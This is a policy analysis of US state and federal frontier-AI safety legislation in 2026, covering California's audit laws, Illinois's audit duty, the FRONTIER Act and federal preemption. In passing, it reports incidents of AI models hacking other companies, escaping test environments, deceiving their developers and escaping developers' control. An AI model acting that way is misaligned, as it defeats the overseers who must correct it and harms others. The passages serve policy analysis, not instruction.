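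LegiScan's *CA SB813* records that a Senate committee held SB 813 in May 2025 and that the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026. The Assembly approved an amended version by 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026, and no senator voted against the final text. By then the break-ins had made AI safety more urgent, but legislators had made the bill milder. An earlier version, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have had a commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for audits. The signed law instead has the state's Government Operations Agency convene working groups to help identify standards, and the California State Senate press release calls the framework voluntary.

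AB 1405 imposes requirements on auditors but not on the companies they audit. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, according to the bill summary published by CalMatters, and the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that the two bills would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

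A frontier developer can therefore still decline to hire an auditor in California. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), one incentive to hire one is that an assessment under SB 813 is relevant, though not conclusive, to the developer's liability if someone later sues it over harm.

California has in effect prepared a supply of auditors without requiring anyone to use them, while Illinois requires audits. The two laws could work together if organisations that California approves also carry out Illinois's audits. Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directs the agency to publish its criteria for the assessing organisations by 1 May 2027 and to complete its first tasks under AB 1405 by 1 December 2027, only a month before Illinois's audit duty begins.

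SB 1119 requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026). California's leaders are evidently willing to make AI companies pay for outside audits, at least where the harm is familiar and parents are demanding action, so a general dislike of audits probably doesn't explain why they dropped the audit from SB 53. They may have doubted whether anyone could competently audit a frontier developer.

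Newsom's order of 18 September asked for advice on placing independent assessors inside large developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify frameworks and risk assessments, and requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also asked whether developers should have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model, including the recent ones. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a definition broad enough to cover many such incidents, but later dropped it to match California.

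The agency recommended more than he had asked about. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

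Newsom's reasons have changed along with his position. In his 2026 order, he repeats the count of leading AI companies in California from his veto message, this time as evidence that growth is "fully compatible with common sense regulations". The count may be out of date, so it doesn't prove that no company left, but his use of it suggests that he is less worried about companies leaving than his critics expected.

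Illinois's example probably mattered less than the summer's events. In the order, Newsom cites attempts to make biological weapons with AI, models that hacked other companies and the lack of action by Congress, but not the laws of other states. The incidents gave California a reason to reconsider audits regardless of what Illinois had done, so the episode is not a clean test of whether California had been afraid to act alone.

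The legislature and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to make the recommendations law. Most California bills take effect the January after they pass, and a faster start requires a two-thirds vote. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028, when Illinois's audit duty also begins.

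## Whether federal action sets a floor or a ceiling

Congress could make most of these state plans irrelevant by passing a preemption statute, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The first proposal would have removed state AI laws without replacing them. The most developed later proposal would write most of the states' disclosure duties into federal law and stop the states from adding to them.

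### From the moratorium to the executive order

The moratorium proposed in 2025 would have kept states from enforcing laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would have exempted laws that help companies deploy AI. Its supporters cut the term from ten years to five before the Senate struck the provision, 99 to 1, on 1 July 2025. Senator Wiener added disclosure duties to SB 53 a week later. If the moratorium had passed, California could have enacted those duties but not enforced them. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of frontier disclosure, because the moratorium would also have blocked state AI laws on many other subjects.

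President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, could not void a state law, since a president has no general power to preempt one. It told federal agencies to put pressure on the states instead:

- The Justice Department was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to identify burdensome state laws. States that had them could lose the part of their federal broadband money that does not go to building networks.
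- Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing such laws, or not enforcing them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.

Most of these federal actions threaten frontier disclosure laws less than other AI laws. The pork ruling makes it hard to challenge a cheap disclosure duty as a burden on interstate commerce. The policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 concerns laws that make a model change its answers, and a law that makes a company publish a safety framework does not do that. A policy statement also gives only an agency's reading of the law and does not bind the courts. The funding conditions are a more general threat, because a state can lose money over a law that no court has found invalid.

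The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, which the order had no power to do. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework targeted laws that impose "undue burdens" and called for a minimally burdensome national standard. For frontier developers, this would have been a ceiling with almost no floor, because the framework proposed no disclosure duty for them.

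The administration itself soon became much less hands-off. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of LawAI traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which federal agencies test new frontier models before release. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. No state disclosure law allows anything so drastic. Bullock concluded that the government had improvised a licensing system from powers never designed for AI, and that Congress should write a proper one.

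### Whether pressure worked without a statute

Colorado looks like a success for the administration. Trump's order named and criticised the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. The legislature rewrote it in May 2026, a month after the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against the law.

The state had begun to retreat well before the executive order and the lawsuit, however. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the 2024 law with reservations and urged legislators to revise it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. The new date forced a decision in the spring of 2026, because the original law would otherwise have taken effect. The federal suit may have strengthened the case for a rewrite, but one was likely anyway. Drafts from before December 2025 would help to separate the effect of federal pressure from the state's own reasons, particularly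 if they already left out the duties that the legislature later dropped.

Utah is a closer test, because its bill concerned frontier developers. HB 286, sponsored by a Republican, would have required large developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it opposed the bill, and the bill did not become law. Most AI bills fail without White House opposition, so this doesn't prove that the opposition caused its failure. But the president belonged to the same party as the sponsor and the legislature's majority, and the White House was objecting to a disclosure duty that the largest developers were already meeting in California.

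Federal pressure did not stop the states that had gone furthest. New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order. Illinois added its audit requirement the following July, and California passed more AI laws in September. Democrats govern all three states. These cases suggest that federal pressure did more to limit which states passed disclosure laws than to weaken the laws that passed, though three states are too few to establish a pattern.

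Colorado and Utah were responding, to the extent they responded at all, to a federal government that could sue them or withhold money. They were not trying to take companies from each other, so none of this is a race to the bottom in the usual sense.

### The two House bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. On 23 July, they introduced its frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with four more sponsors from both parties, and records that the House sent it to two committees.

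Both bills borrow heavily from state laws. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the thresholds of 10^26 operations, 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage, and its audit clause closely follows Illinois's. The table compares the two bills with the state laws. Its column for the June draft relies on the Future of Privacy Forum, Bullock and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

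| Provision | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Same | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
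| Theft of weights or loss of control that injures nobody | Not reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Outside review | Yearly compliance audit in Illinois only | Licensed verifier every six months | Yearly compliance audit; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier |
| Power to halt a model | None | None | Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
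| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | For reports of violations of federal law | None |
| State laws displaced | | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model | New duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |
| Length of preemption | | Three years | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act requires more of developers than any state does on several points. OpenAI did not have to report its July break-in under SB 53, but it probably would have under this bill, which counts any loss of control of a frontier model as an incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, interprets the definition as covering any model that escapes from its test environment. Penalties also accrue daily, so a developer that published its framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million.

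Under the bill, states would lose control over the content of the rules but keep some power to enforce them. A state attorney general could choose to receive the incident reports and risk summaries that developers send to the Commerce Department, and could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules. A federal suit over the same violation would take priority.

The June draft's preemption clause was broader and harder to interpret. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) listed the three frontier laws as ones the draft would "federalize" and other laws as ones it would preempt. As Roll Call noted, the draft itself makes no such distinction. The laws listed as preempted include California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have displaced it without imposing a similar duty on smaller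 developers.

Bullock thought replacing the state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones would be a reasonable compromise, but doubted courts would read the draft so narrowly. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so there is no precedent for its meaning. The Future of Privacy Forum gave the example of a chatbot law, which would probably survive if it governs how a company offers the chatbot to the public, but might not if it requires changes to the model's training. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft takes the existing floor of state law and "turns it into a federal ceiling".

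The FRONTIER Act addresses part of that criticism by naming the three subjects on which it would override state law and leaving others, such as child safety and privacy, to the states. According to a release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, this satisfied Public Knowledge, a consumer group that now supports the bill. AB 2013 would apparently survive, because the new clause covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

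Within the three subjects, though, the ceiling covers more companies than the floor. The federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whereas the ban on state rules applies to developers of any AI model. The bill would stop California from requiring a company that had trained a model with half that much computing power to publish a safety framework, even though the federal duties would not apply to that company. The Commerce Department could raise the computing and revenue thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could extend the duties to them.

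The bill does not delay preemption, so the bar on state rules would apply as soon as the president signed it. Developers would then have a year to publish a federal framework, and the department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports. This would leave another gap, because in the meantime California could not enforce duties that have applied since January 2026, and no federal duty would yet have replaced them. OpenAI's June blueprint drew a similar objection.

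The Canary Institute also pointed out that nothing in the bill makes preemption depend on the federal duties remaining in force. If a company persuaded a court that the disclosure duties violate its right to free speech, the court could strike them down and leave the bar on state rules in place. Adding a sentence that makes the bar depend on the duties would fix this.

Enforcement would also need money. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which currently receives $15 million. The Canary Institute reads the FRONTIER Act as giving its new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security no appropriation. A federal rule stricter than Illinois's on paper could protect people less if nobody has the staff to check on developers.

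The clause would also stop California from requiring independent tests of frontier models, one of the ideas the state is now considering, because outside evaluation is one of the three subjects. Oddly, it does not mention bans on releasing dangerous models or orders to shut them down. As the clause is worded, New York could bring back the release ban it dropped in 2026 but could not ask for a more detailed framework. Developers would no doubt argue that the Commerce Secretary's emergency power leaves no room for a state ban, and a court might agree.

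### Illinois's audit under each proposal

Illinois's yearly audit shows how much these differences matter, because it is the most expensive duty in the three state laws. Without federal action, a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue that has spent $5 billion on AI over the past three years must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The table assumes Congress had passed the moratorium in its ten-year form in July 2025 and passes the other bills on 1 March 2027.

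| Federal action | Illinois's audit duty | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 2025 | Unenforceable until 2035 | Nothing |
| Executive Order 14365 | Stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Illinois gives way | Nothing |
| White House framework | Probably barred, as regulation of AI development | Nothing proposed |
| June draft | Probably barred until March 2030 | Licensed verifier by March 2028, then every six months |
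| FRONTIER Act | Probably barred for good | Yearly compliance audit from March 2028 |
| Trahan's November revisions | Survives where it is stricter than federal law | Federal audit applies as well |

Either House bill would require the developer to hire an outside reviewer, only about two months later than Illinois does. The June draft would have given it the more demanding review, by a licensed verifier who judges whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Illinois's auditor checks only whether the developer kept its promises. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. The Canary Institute estimates that roughly five companies qualify. The bill goes well beyond Illinois for those companies, since their verifiers must report at least every six months on whether safeguards are good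 enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Bullock gives a reason to prefer the federal version even where the duties look alike. Illinois's law lets developers choose and pay their auditors and gives no agency explicit power to write detailed standards for them, so he expects auditors to compete for business by being undemanding. Under both federal bills, an agency would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence. But the FRONTIER Act's ordinary yearly audit, the one that most resembles Illinois's, doesn't require a licensed auditor, so his objection applies to that audit too.

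Some companies would escape audits altogether. A business with $2 billion in revenue that trained one model above the threshold but spent only $600 million on AI in three years would need an audit under Illinois's law. It would not need one under the FRONTIER Act, because it falls short of $1 billion in AI spending. Conversely, a developer with $300 million in revenue and $4 billion in spending would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. The second company is probably more worrying, and the federal test is better designed to cover it.

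Whether the FRONTIER Act would bar the Illinois audit depends partly on the word "new". The bill forbids states to adopt or enforce requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. Illinois could argue that an audit nearly identical to the federal one imposes nothing new. The sponsors evidently disagree, since the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The argument might still protect a state rule that matched the federal one exactly.

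In November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions that would keep stricter state laws, making federal law a floor instead of a ceiling. Someone would still have to decide what counts as stricter. Illinois's audit covers the company with $600 million in AI spending and checks its reporting as well as its framework, but the federal system is more thorough for the largest developers. Illinois might lose its audit if courts compared the two laws as a whole, but would probably keep it if they compared them one duty at a time.

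### State clauses that accept federal standards

A federal floor would leave developers subject to both federal and state rules, but the overlap would be smaller where state laws accept an equivalent federal standard in place of their own. California and New York do so only for incident reports, while Illinois also does so for safety frameworks and audits.

The two House bills would fare differently under these clauses if Congress passed them without preemption. The June draft's 15-day deadline matches California's, but New York and Illinois would have little reason to treat it as equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. California might also reject the draft, because it did not count a model's deception of its developer as an incident. The FRONTIER Act has a 72-hour deadline and counts such deception as an incident, so all three states could probably accept it.

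According to Morrison Foerster, the clauses also serve to reduce the risk that a court will infer that federal law leaves no room for state law. If a developer can satisfy the state by obeying the federal rule, the two are less likely to conflict. The clauses would not protect state law if Congress displaced it expressly, as both House bills would.

Equivalence clauses also weaken the case for a federal ceiling. If companies mainly want to avoid duplicate work, a federal floor with these clauses would remove much of it while still letting states add duties that Congress had left out. But state officials have broad discretion over which federal standards qualify, so a company that wanted certainty would still prefer a ceiling.

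### The Senate talks and the November elections

Senators have discussed a stricter trade. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that in September John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws. In return, developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The negotiators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to test their models with government experts.

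That would be a ceiling far above anything the states have enacted, and closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Preemption therefore can't be judged only by whether it lets states go further, because a state that lost its right to demand a framework might gain more protection from a federal power to stop a dangerous release. That protection would depend on the government using the power, and a state could do little if it did not.

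Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Bills the present Congress has not passed expire then, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January. If Congress then preempted state laws, it would displace laws already in force in three states, although Illinois's framework and audit duties do not start until 2028.

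The elections also put Democrats who want to keep stricter state laws, as Trahan's revisions would, in a much better position to insist on it. According to Bullock, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed. From January, supporters of preemption will need Democratic leaders even to schedule a vote, and Cruz will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee, which would normally handle such a bill.

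The new majority can block a ceiling more easily than it can enact a floor. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who has sought to override state AI laws since 2025, could veto one that left those laws in place. The news site Transformer judged after the elections that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need his signature. If neither side gives way, the three state laws will remain the only American rules that require frontier developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk.
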